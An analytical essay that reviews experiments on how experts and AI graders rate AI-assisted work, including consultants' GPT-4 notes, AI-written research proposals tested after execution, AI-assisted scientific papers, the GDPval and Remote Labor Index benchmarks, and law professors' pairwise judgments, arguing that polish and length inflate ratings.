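Consultants who used GPT-4 wrote notes that were more often wrong but rated higher than those of consultants without AI. Those who also received an overview of prompt engineering were wrong most often and had the highest ratings. They were also the quickest, finishing in 26 minutes on average, compared with 38 minutes for those without AI. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, GPT-4 and the overview must have caused both the additional errors and the higher ratings.

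If the researchers had collected only the ratings, they would have concluded that GPT-4 improved the notes by 18% to 25%. The working paper called this rating "recommendation quality", but the journal article calls it "subjective coherence quality". The second name is much more accurate, because a coherent note can still recommend that a company invest in the wrong brand.

The researchers tried several versions of the task to find one that GPT-4 would get wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and documents, so the drop in correct answers doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in general. Newer models may well solve the task. The experiment is more useful as evidence about ratings, because it shows how graders respond when a note is well written but its recommendation is wrong.

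### Comparing only the wrong answers

Notes with a wrong answer that were written with GPT-4 got ratings 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong notes written without it. They also scored higher than the average right answer from a consultant without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI improves presentation and argument even when the analysis is flawed.

That is probably true, but this comparison is weaker than the one between whole groups. Although the researchers assigned GPT-4 at random, the consultants who answered wrongly with it may differ from those who answered wrongly without it. Only about 20 consultants chose the wrong brand without AI, and they may have been unusually careless or weak at analysis. About 50 chose it with GPT-4 and the overview. Many of those 50 would presumably have been right on their own, and they may also be better writers. Their wrong answers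 could then look better than those of the 20 even if GPT-4 did not improve their writing.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in people explains about 0.4 points of the 1.4-point gain, and probably less, because the researchers already adjusted for how coherent each consultant's note was on the earlier task. The calculation assumes that everyone who would have been wrong without AI was also wrong with it. About 16 of every 40 wrong answers in the overview group then came from people who would have been wrong anyway, and 24 came from people who would have been right without GPT-4. It also assumes that, without AI, those 24 would have written as well as the average consultant with a right answer, who scored 5.95. The average for all 40 would then have been about 5.7 without GPT-4, compared with 5.33 for consultants who gave wrong answers without AI.

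Most of the gain therefore seems to come from GPT-4, although the small number of wrong answers leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the overview group runs from almost zero to nearly 3 points.

### Were the graders wrong?

A high rating for a wrong answer is not necessarily a mistake by the grader. The researchers asked graders to rate how coherent and persuasive an answer was, and an argument for the wrong brand can be both.

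However, the rating was also meant to reflect how well consultants supported their arguments, so a grader who knew the documents well should have taken points off a note that missed the decisive details in the interviews. In the group without AI, right answers scored only 0.63 points higher than wrong ones. Some of that difference probably comes from better writing, so graders can have given only a little credit for being right. GPT-4 raised the average rating by 1.05 points, or by 1.47 when consultants also received the overview.

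The rubric also favoured detail, since suggested actions earned top marks only with an elaborate description of how to carry them out. GPT-4 can easily produce such descriptions for any brand, even if the brand is the wrong choice.

The BCG consultants who marked the recommendations as right or wrong had no such trouble, because they were checking for a specific answer. But the head of a real company, like the people who rated coherence, would not know the right answer in advance, and a persuasive note might make him less inclined to look for it in the interviews.

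### Does agreement rule out bias?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that biased graders are unlikely to explain their findings on the shoe task, because different kinds of graders agreed. They describe this agreement as "strong evidence against systematic evaluator bias" and against the idea that AI-generated content fools graders. Later in the article, they acknowledge that subjective measures may contain bias and call this a key limitation of the study.

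The agreement does rule out some explanations. Design students found larger gains than MBA students when they read whole answers, which would be unlikely if the MBA students had liked the AI-assisted answers only because they sounded like business school. GPT-4 may grade its own writing more favorably, but that cannot explain the human grades.

But agreement cannot rule out a bias that all the graders share, and MBA students, design students and GPT-4 all read the same long, fluent answers. The most relevant check was to change what graders saw. When the researchers did this by splitting up the lists of ideas, the gain was less than a third as large. Some of that drop has other causes, as explained above, but the methods did not all give the same result.

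The clothing case is an even clearer warning, because its coherence ratings rose while the share of right answers fell. Those ratings also combined scores from BCG consultants and business students. The graders were not rating correctness, so the rise in ratings does not prove that they were biased. However, the graders of the shoe task were also scoring qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness, and that task had no right answer to compare their scores with.

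Agreement within each group of graders shows only that the grades are reliable, and even that is less certain than the researchers' highest figure suggests. The researchers report a Gwet's AC2 coefficient of 0.81 for the MBA students, which by convention counts as almost perfect agreement. The version they used is lenient about small differences. On a 10-point scale, it treats two grades three points apart as 89% in agreement before correcting for chance. A stricter measure, the intraclass correlation, averaged only 0.34 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 across questions. It is lower partly because it penalises differences in harshness, and the graders' average marks ranged from 4.0 to 7.1. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of 0.34 gives three graders a combined reliability of about 0.61, which is still enough to compare groups of more than 120 consultants.

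## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

No company made the shoes that BCG's consultants planned, so nobody knows whether the shoes in the higher-rated plans would have sold better. Research ideas are easier to test, because another researcher can carry one out and see whether it works. Three computer scientists at Stanford University tested ideas this way across two linked studies. In the first, experts rated ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from other experts. In the second, researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea, and the AI ideas were no longer rated higher.

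The AI ideas came from a model working alone, so the studies show how well experts judge AI-written proposals, but not how much AI helps a researcher who uses it.

### Proposals from experts and from a model

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write a proposal within ten days for a new way of prompting language models. Each proposal addressed one of seven topics, such as coding, mathematics or social bias. The five researchers whose proposals were rated highest earned another $1,000.

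The researchers matched each expert's proposal with one on the same topic from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system looked up related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but all except about 200 were near-duplicates. It expanded the distinct ideas into full proposals and ranked them by repeatedly picking the better of two. For a third group, Si chose the best of the system's proposals by hand.

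Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They spent about half an hour on each review and gave scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Experts | AI | AI, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
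| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

When each idea counts once, the AI ideas score significantly higher than the experts' ideas for novelty, and the ones Si chose also score higher for excitement. The experts may not have offered their best work. Of the 49 experts, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts ranked their submitted idea at around the top 43% of their past ideas.

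Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. A proposal that sounded new could therefore score well overall even if it would be hard to carry out.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them at random into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, where reviewers read finished papers with results.

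### Rewriting every idea in one style

All proposals followed a template with sections for the problem, motivation, method, experiments, worked examples and a fallback plan. This still left differences in tone, since people may write less formally than a model, so Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style before the reviewers saw them. They told it to change only wording and formatting and to keep every example and detail, except that it should replace older versions of Claude and Llama, two families of AI models, with the latest ones. Si then checked every expert's proposal to make sure the rewriting had preserved its content.

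In a small test, expert judges correctly told AI ideas from human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Unlike ordinary blinding, rewriting also evens out fluency, grammar and layout by raising the rougher texts to the standard of the smoother ones. Reviewers may still be too generous to well-written proposals, but this should give neither the AI ideas nor the human ones much of an advantage.

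The method's most obvious limit is length. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the experts' 902. The rewriting could not have closed this gap because the model was not allowed to add or remove details. The extra words may have contained useful information or may only have made the proposals look more thorough.

The rewriting also had to leave method names unchanged, so a name that makes a method sound new could still sway a reviewer. AI ideas in the second study included "Empathetic Cascading Networks" and "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation", while one expert's idea was called "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge", though some experts chose grand titles too.

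The judges' guesses also leave some doubt about how well the source was hidden. If the judges had made 40 guesses, for example, a result of 50% would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 65%. Rewriting also suits research proposals better than press releases, where it would remove part of what graders should reward.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with an expert's idea and 24 with an AI idea, and they spent 103 hours on average.

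A new group of 58 reviewers then read the papers and the code, again without knowing the source of the ideas, and wrote 181 reviews. The table compares their scores with those the same ideas received as proposals.

| | Experts: before → after | Change | AI: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
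| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterward. When each idea counts once, the final differences between the groups are not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' did. When each review counts separately, the experts' final lead is significant on every measure except novelty. However, four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

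The drops differ significantly while the final scores do not, mainly because the drops include the AI ideas' initial lead, which was already significant. For effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 1.17 points before and trailed by 0.66 afterwards, so the drops differ by the sum of the two, 1.83 points. Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with itself also removes variation in quality between ideas, but it can't have removed much, because the scores before and after were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.32 and 0.21. The difference in drops is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they turn out worse than experts' ideas.

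The low correlations suggest that reviewers could hardly predict which proposals would succeed, even among those written by experts. The estimates are imprecise, however, because there were so few projects.

### Other explanations for the drop

Some of the drop probably comes from luck in the first ratings. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had higher initial scores than AI ideas in general, and the experts' ideas they carried out had lower initial scores than experts' ideas in general on every measure except novelty. The table shows the AI ideas' lead over the experts' ideas.

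| | All proposals | Proposals later carried out | The same ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | +0.38 | +1.17 | −0.66 |
| Excitement | +0.62 | +1.25 | −0.59 |
| Novelty | +0.76 | +0.87 | −0.17 |
| Overall | +0.14 | +0.79 | −0.56 |

Each proposal had only two to four reviewers, and they barely agreed, so a high score often came from a generous reviewer. New reviewers would probably have given the high-scoring ideas lower scores even if nobody had run an experiment. If a second round of reviews had brought both groups all the way back to the averages for all proposals, the AI ideas' lead in effectiveness before the experiments would have been 0.38 points, and the swing afterwards would have been 1.04 points instead of 1.83. By a rough calculation, 1.04 points is close to the smallest difference that a study of 43 projects can distinguish from chance. The true swing is probably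 between these two figures, because some of the high-scoring ideas must really have been better than average.

Reviewers also judge results by stricter criteria than proposals. The first reviewers rated how likely an idea was to work, and the second rated whether it had beaten established methods. Stricter criteria may explain why the experts' overall scores fell by 0.63 points while their other scores hardly moved. But reviewers used the same form for AI and expert ideas, so strictness can explain the larger drop for AI ideas only if those ideas had more of the faults that the second reviewers looked for, in which case the drop reflects a real weakness.

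Another possibility is that the people carrying out the ideas changed them for the worse. Si and colleagues let them change experimental details but not the proposed method, and counted about three changes per project for both experts' ideas and AI ideas. Reviewers who compared the papers with outlines of the original ideas rated them about equally faithful, at 6.5 out of 10 for experts' ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas.

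In six projects, all of them based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these proposals, for a method of adapting a model's answers to different cultures, included ratings from native speakers. A reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six projects does not change the main result.

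Effort may also have differed, since researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each expert idea. But reviewers gave both groups' code the same quality score, so careless work is unlikely to be the main cause. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Only one left because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out, and Si and colleagues attributed the other departures to personal reasons.

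### What the first reviewers could not see

Polish cannot explain all of the AI ideas' early lead because the rewriting had made the prose more uniform, although the AI ideas' greater length may explain some of it. A more likely reason is that the proposals contained plausible details that reviewers had no practical way to check. One AI proposal planned an experiment with a nonexistent dataset of ethical dilemmas. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information it needed. A reviewer with 30 minutes has little time to check such details and may reasonably assume that whoever wrote a specific plan has looked into it.

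Reviewers of proposals also had to guess the results. Some wrote that their score assumed the experiments would succeed. Once the results were in, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had overlooked. One AI method for making a model more empathetic performed little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. A well-argued proposal can get a high rating and still be wrong, as happened with the consultants' notes that recommended the wrong clothing brand.

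The drop in novelty needs a different explanation, since failed experiments do not make an idea less new. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of the whole project, a reverse halo effect. If so, the second ratings are also somewhat biased, and the effectiveness score is the most trustworthy because reviewers based it on measured results. But reviewers may also have understood a method better once someone had built it, and recognised it from earlier work.

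Some evidence supports this second possibility. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for earlier sources of 50 AI-written research documents, 36 of which were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system. The experts found that 24% of the 50 documents copied or borrowed heavily from existing work without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this. These documents included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The system's check for copying had discarded only about 1% of proposals.

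This shows that an AI proposal can score highly for novelty because the reviewer does not recognise its source. We can't conclude from it that experts are more original, because Gupta and Pruthi did not run the same search on any human proposals, and reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study noted that several experts' ideas combined or slightly changed existing techniques.

Nobody appears to have repeated the execution study with new ideas, and models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well produce ideas that hold up better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) tests part of the study's conclusion by comparing untested rewrites of research ideas with the versions the original researchers had carried out. Judged by the text alone, the untested rewrite came out ahead in 10 of 26 pairs, and allowing a search for related papers did not prevent this. Nobody tried the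 rewrites, so some may actually have been better.

Another study, HindSight, compared AI models' novelty ratings of research ideas with later research. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports that the ideas a model rated as more novel were less likely to match that research. This is a reason for caution about the models' ratings, but an idea can also fail to match because it is so unusual that nobody else has pursued it.

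Automated experiments could make such tests much cheaper. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes newer work in which Si and colleagues used software to carry out ideas for training language models. A search guided by the results found methods that beat the standard ones, so AI ideas can succeed when experiments filter out the failures.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

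Reviewers of finished papers can see the results, so they should depend less on how the text sounds. Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) examined whether complex writing still indicates a good paper. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers share work before peer review. To detect AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, measured how its word choice differed from that of the originals, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts.

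Their measure of complexity was the Flesch Reading Ease score with its sign reversed. The original score is:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65. One with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21, which indicates much more complex text. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a precise technical sentence and a pompous one can get the same score.

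The researchers measured merit by whether papers posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They checked about 178,000 papers on arXiv, 59,000 on bioRxiv and 32,000 on SSRN. On all three sites, AI-assisted papers had more complex prose on average. In these papers, unlike in the others, more complex prose was associated with a lower chance of publication. This reversal remained after adjusting for field and month of posting, and it also appeared for longer words and promotional language.

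Data from Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that complex prose no longer indicates merit once AI can write it. This fits the data better than their own stronger conclusion, that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. If the prose had successfully disguised weak papers, reviewers should have accepted more of them, but the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose did worst. Any bias toward polish was too weak to prevent this.

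It is also unclear whether the prose itself mattered. The AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose may be those whose authors edited the model's text least, and these authors may also have been less careful with their research. Researchers who started using AI posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who did not, depending on the site, so they may have been writing up projects they would once have abandoned.

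### What later studies of papers found

The closest follow-up, *More Versus Better*, comes from editors of *Organization Science*, the journal that published the BCG experiment. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, including rejected ones. They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to estimate how much of each abstract AI wrote. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, while reading ease fell by 1.28 standard deviations over five years. Heavily AI-written submissions accounted for nearly all of both changes.

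Gartenberg and colleagues treat low reading ease as a sign of bad writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a sign of complexity, which once went with merit. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn't help you get them published* quotes the journal's figures, which show that submissions with a lot of AI writing did badly. The rate of rejection without review was nearly 30 percentage points higher for submissions with more than 30% AI writing than for the rest. Editors invited revisions of 3.2% of submissions with at least 70% AI writing, and of more than three times that share of submissions with little AI writing. Submissions with 15% to 30% AI writing did slightly better than average.

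The editors think they and their colleagues probably rejected these papers for their quality, without recognising the AI writing. That is plausible, but the rejection rates alone cannot confirm it, because a dislike of AI-sounding prose would produce the same pattern.

Two other studies found more favourable results for AI-assisted work. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 published papers in health informatics. AI-assisted papers gathered citations about as quickly as others in their first two years and appeared in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. But reviewers had already rejected the papers they thought weak, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI-assisted manuscripts in general.

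Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, compared social and behavioural scientists who used AI for writing with similar authors who did not. The AI users published 72% more papers in 2025, in journals whose average ranking was about 1% higher, though the gain in ranking did not hold in every analysis. The ranking of their best journal placement each year rose by 5%, and that of their worst fell by 3%. Reviewers evidently found the extra papers good enough to accept. Neither study tested whether complex prose still goes with better research.

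## Professional work compared side by side by experts

Most professional work can't be tested by experiment the way a research idea can, so researchers at OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The researchers made 220 of the tasks public and used these for the comparisons.

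Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a PDF manual for handling reservations. The instructions ask for a manual that is easy to follow and professionally branded, so polish is part of the assignment.

Experts in the same occupation received the instructions, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. A comparison took over an hour on average, so they had more time to check substance than the reviewers of Si and colleagues' research proposals, who spent half an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in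 47.6% of its comparisons.

### How well the source was hidden

Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. They acknowledge that graders may still have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which were another clue. A grader who recognised the model's work could also infer that the other deliverable came from a person.

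Rewriting everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did, would not suit these tasks, because the layout of a slide deck is part of what the client wants. The researchers could have asked graders to guess which deliverable came from a model, but they don't report doing so. We therefore can't tell how often graders recognised AI work, or whether recognising it raised or lowered the models' scores.

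### How often the graders agreed

The researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated:

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Two experts who looked at the same deliverables agreed 71% of the time by this measure. An expert and OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed 66% of the time.

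Some of this agreement would arise by chance. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5% of its comparisons. If two graders each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time, with no ties, they would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²). For GPT-5, which won 39%, they would agree 52% of the time. An average of 71% across strong and weak models therefore shows only modest agreement beyond chance.

The automated grader agreed least with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models rate their own answers more highly. The grader also lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so a few of their documents have the wrong layout when it grades them. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main graders.

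The researchers also asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of its losing deliverables as unfit for use, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. They thought 23% were better than the professional's work, and the remaining 48% or so were usable but worse.

The researchers don't report a similar check of the comparisons that GPT-5 won, where polish bias would be most likely to affect the verdict. A rough calculation suggests that a second set of experts would have reversed many of those verdicts too. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and 23% of those losses were reversed, which is 14% of all comparisons. If the two sets of experts were interchangeable, reversals of wins should be equally common, so they would affect 14 of every 39 wins, or about 36%. This estimate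 ignores ties, and the second experts answered a different question from the first, so the true figure could be quite different.

### What good formatting earns

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall score, but in the experts' written explanations it stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations and careful attention to instructions. Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led.

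This does not prove that graders overvalued layout. Tasks that call for plain text tend to come from different occupations than tasks that call for slides. The researchers also ran Claude through its consumer app, with a special file-creation feature, but gave OpenAI's models different tools. And the experts' explanations may be incomplete, since people often fail to notice what influenced their ratings, as happened with the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

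A test with GPT-5 gives a more direct estimate. The researchers prompted the model to convert each page or slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix what it found. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

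Most of the prompt concerned formatting, but it also included instructions for GPT-5 to check that it had followed the task's instructions and to avoid needless length. Some of the 5 points may come from these additions rather than from better formatting. But nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, so fixing all of them might have added more than 5 points.

Some of the gain also reflects real quality, since a client who receives a report full of black squares has good reason to complain. In the three-term model, the test gives a rough estimate of b, the credit graders give for formatting, but not of b*, the credit formatting deserves.

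Five points matter more than they may seem to, because Patwardhan and colleagues use win rates to estimate how much time AI could save. They imagine a professional who has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand

A task takes 404 minutes on average by hand. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its work takes 109. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is 360 minutes, which saves 44. If 5 points of the win rate reflected polish that did not make the work more useful, the saving would fall to 24 minutes. At a win rate of about 28%, there would be no saving. The estimate understates the saving in one respect, because it treats every losing deliverable as useless even though experts considered about 71% of them usable or better than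 the professional's. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

### Scores since 2025

Scores on GDPval rose quickly. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reports roughly 74% for the best model, counting ties. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard has one measure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, so such figures need some care.

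OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in autumn 2026, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version of the public tasks that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs with AI models as graders. Its results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with 1866. Professionals' work is rated about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article about the previous version.

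On the usual Elo scale, the predicted win rate is:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

If the baseline is still 1000, Claude Opus 5.5's 866-point lead means it should beat a professional more than 99% of the time. The 74% in OpenAI's human comparisons corresponds to a lead of only about 180 points. Newer models are better, which explains some of the difference. But AI graders may also reward AI work more than experts would, and a model can raise its rating by beating other models, without any new comparison with a person. The rating is therefore not good evidence that experts would prefer the model's work 99% of the time.

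### Freelance projects

AI agents do much worse in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gave them real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. A project counted as a success if evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, around the time Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6% on GDPval. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore fails on about four in five freelance projects, although its GDPval-AA rating suggests that it should almost never lose to a professional.

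Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index judge whether work is "at least as good" differently from how GDPval's experts judge a win or tie, though the two standards sound alike. On GDPval, an expert chooses between two anonymous deliverables, so an attractive layout can decide a close comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators use the professional's work as the benchmark for what a reasonable client would accept. An agent fails if it leaves out a required file or delivers a broken one, however good the rest looks.

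This stricter standard probably explains only part of the gap. Judging whether work is acceptable does not by itself produce low scores. If GDPval had counted every deliverable that the second group of experts considered usable, including those that lost the comparison, GPT-5's score would have risen from 39% to about 82%.

The tasks also differ. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and its instructions include the necessary context. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. Its win rates were also lower on tasks that take longer. The Remote Labor Index includes larger creative and technical projects, such as games, architectural designs and animated videos, where an agent has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result.

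Researchers could separate the two explanations by having experts judge the same deliverables both ways. The Remote Labor Index would still rely on evaluators' opinions of what a client would accept, so it would not be a check on outcomes. Polish can influence those opinions too, although in a design project the client is paying for much of that polish.

### Law professors choosing between answers

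Polish is easier to measure in professional work that consists only of text. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who teach contract law with the same textbook. The professors answered 40 questions like those students ask after class, such as whether a counteroffer cancels the original offer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, an AI tool with access to the textbook, answered the same questions. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one in each pair they would rather give to a student.

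The 16 judges made 2,918 comparisons. The AI answers beat professors' answers about 75% of the time, and every judge preferred the AI answers on average. Judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to learning, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research, so the professors did not have the chance to do their best work. Earlier, the researchers had suggested that they imagine a long line of students waiting. This is a reasonable way to imitate office hours, but it favours a model that can produce a complete, well-edited paragraph in seconds.

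The researchers tried to limit polish by evening out typography and telling the models to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if a question needed it. They based this range on sample answers from the professors, but a quarter of those samples had fewer than 50 words, so the limits kept the models from giving the very short answers that professors could still write.

To find out what influenced the judges, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer with simple text counts, then estimated how well differences in these features predicted which answer won. The table converts their results into the chance that a judge prefers an answer with one standard deviation more of a feature, if the two answers are otherwise equal.

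| Feature | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Length | 65% |
| Confident tone | 51% (not significant) |
| Nuanced reasoning | 50% (not significant) |
| Structure | 50% (not significant) |
| References to legal sources | 49% (not significant) |
| Ease of reading | 43% |
| Questions and other teaching aids | 41% |

Length mattered most, while structure and a confident tone had no clear effect. Judges tended to prefer answers that scored as harder to read on the Flesch formula, but in legal writing long words may be the correct terms.

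Salinas and colleagues then used the seven features to predict how often the AI answers would win. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and found that the AI answers consistently won more often than predicted. The difference was largest in the group with the lowest predicted win rate. Length and the other measured features therefore can't fully explain the preference for the AI answers.

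Better content is a plausible explanation for the rest, as the researchers conclude, but the rest also includes any polish they did not measure. Counting words or question marks does not capture grammar, smooth transitions or hurried, awkward phrasing. Length can also reflect substance, because a longer answer may win by including an exception that the shorter one left out. The analysis therefore doesn't cleanly separate polish from substance.

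The harm flags are some evidence that the AI answers were better in substance. A professor who thinks an answer would mislead students is probably reacting to a mistake in it. But the full label was "Low Quality: Harms student learning", so some judges may have used it for answers that were merely short or careless. The professors had marked 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, so a better check would have been for independent experts to score the answers to those questions as right or wrong.

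Salinas and colleagues also argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because the judges agreed with each other more than their common preference for AI required. But the researchers compared agreement with the mathematical minimum, which is lower than the level expected by chance. If every judge picked Gemini's answer 76% of the time without reading either answer, two judges would agree about 63% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Actual agreement was about 65% for questions about legal doctrine and hypothetical cases, 68% for questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77% for policy questions. This is fairly strong evidence of a shared standard for policy questions and weak evidence for the others. However, the researchers report that a separate analysis of correlations between judges also supports their view.

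### Rubrics or pairwise verdicts?

GDPval and the study of law professors both rely on pairwise comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *JUDGMENTBENCH* whether rubrics would work better. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks from the AI company Harvey, along with rubrics written by legal experts. For each task, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers whose depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance were excellent, good or intermediate.

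The researchers recruited 51 lawyers, who alternated between the two methods. Each lawyer scored three answers with the rubric on one task, then compared three answers in pairs on the next. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The researchers then checked how closely each method's results matched the intended order of quality.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
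| Correlation with the intended order, after combining lawyers | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(For the rubric, a judgment favours the answer with the higher score, and a tie counts as half.)

Pairwise comparison looks much better, especially after combining the lawyers' verdicts. A modest individual tendency produces a reliable ranking when there are many verdicts. But combining verdicts, like averaging scores, does not remove a bias that the lawyers share.

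The answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a grader who ignored the law and always picked the longer answer would have scored far above the lawyers' 66.9%. Success on this test therefore doesn't show that a method can tell substance from polish.

Yang and colleagues had Claude write longer versions of the weaker answers, which exceeded the excellent answers by about as many words as the originals had fallen short. If an excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 pairs again, with the excellent answers unchanged. Preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

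The researchers divided the original preference into a part linked to length (L) and a remainder (Q):

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

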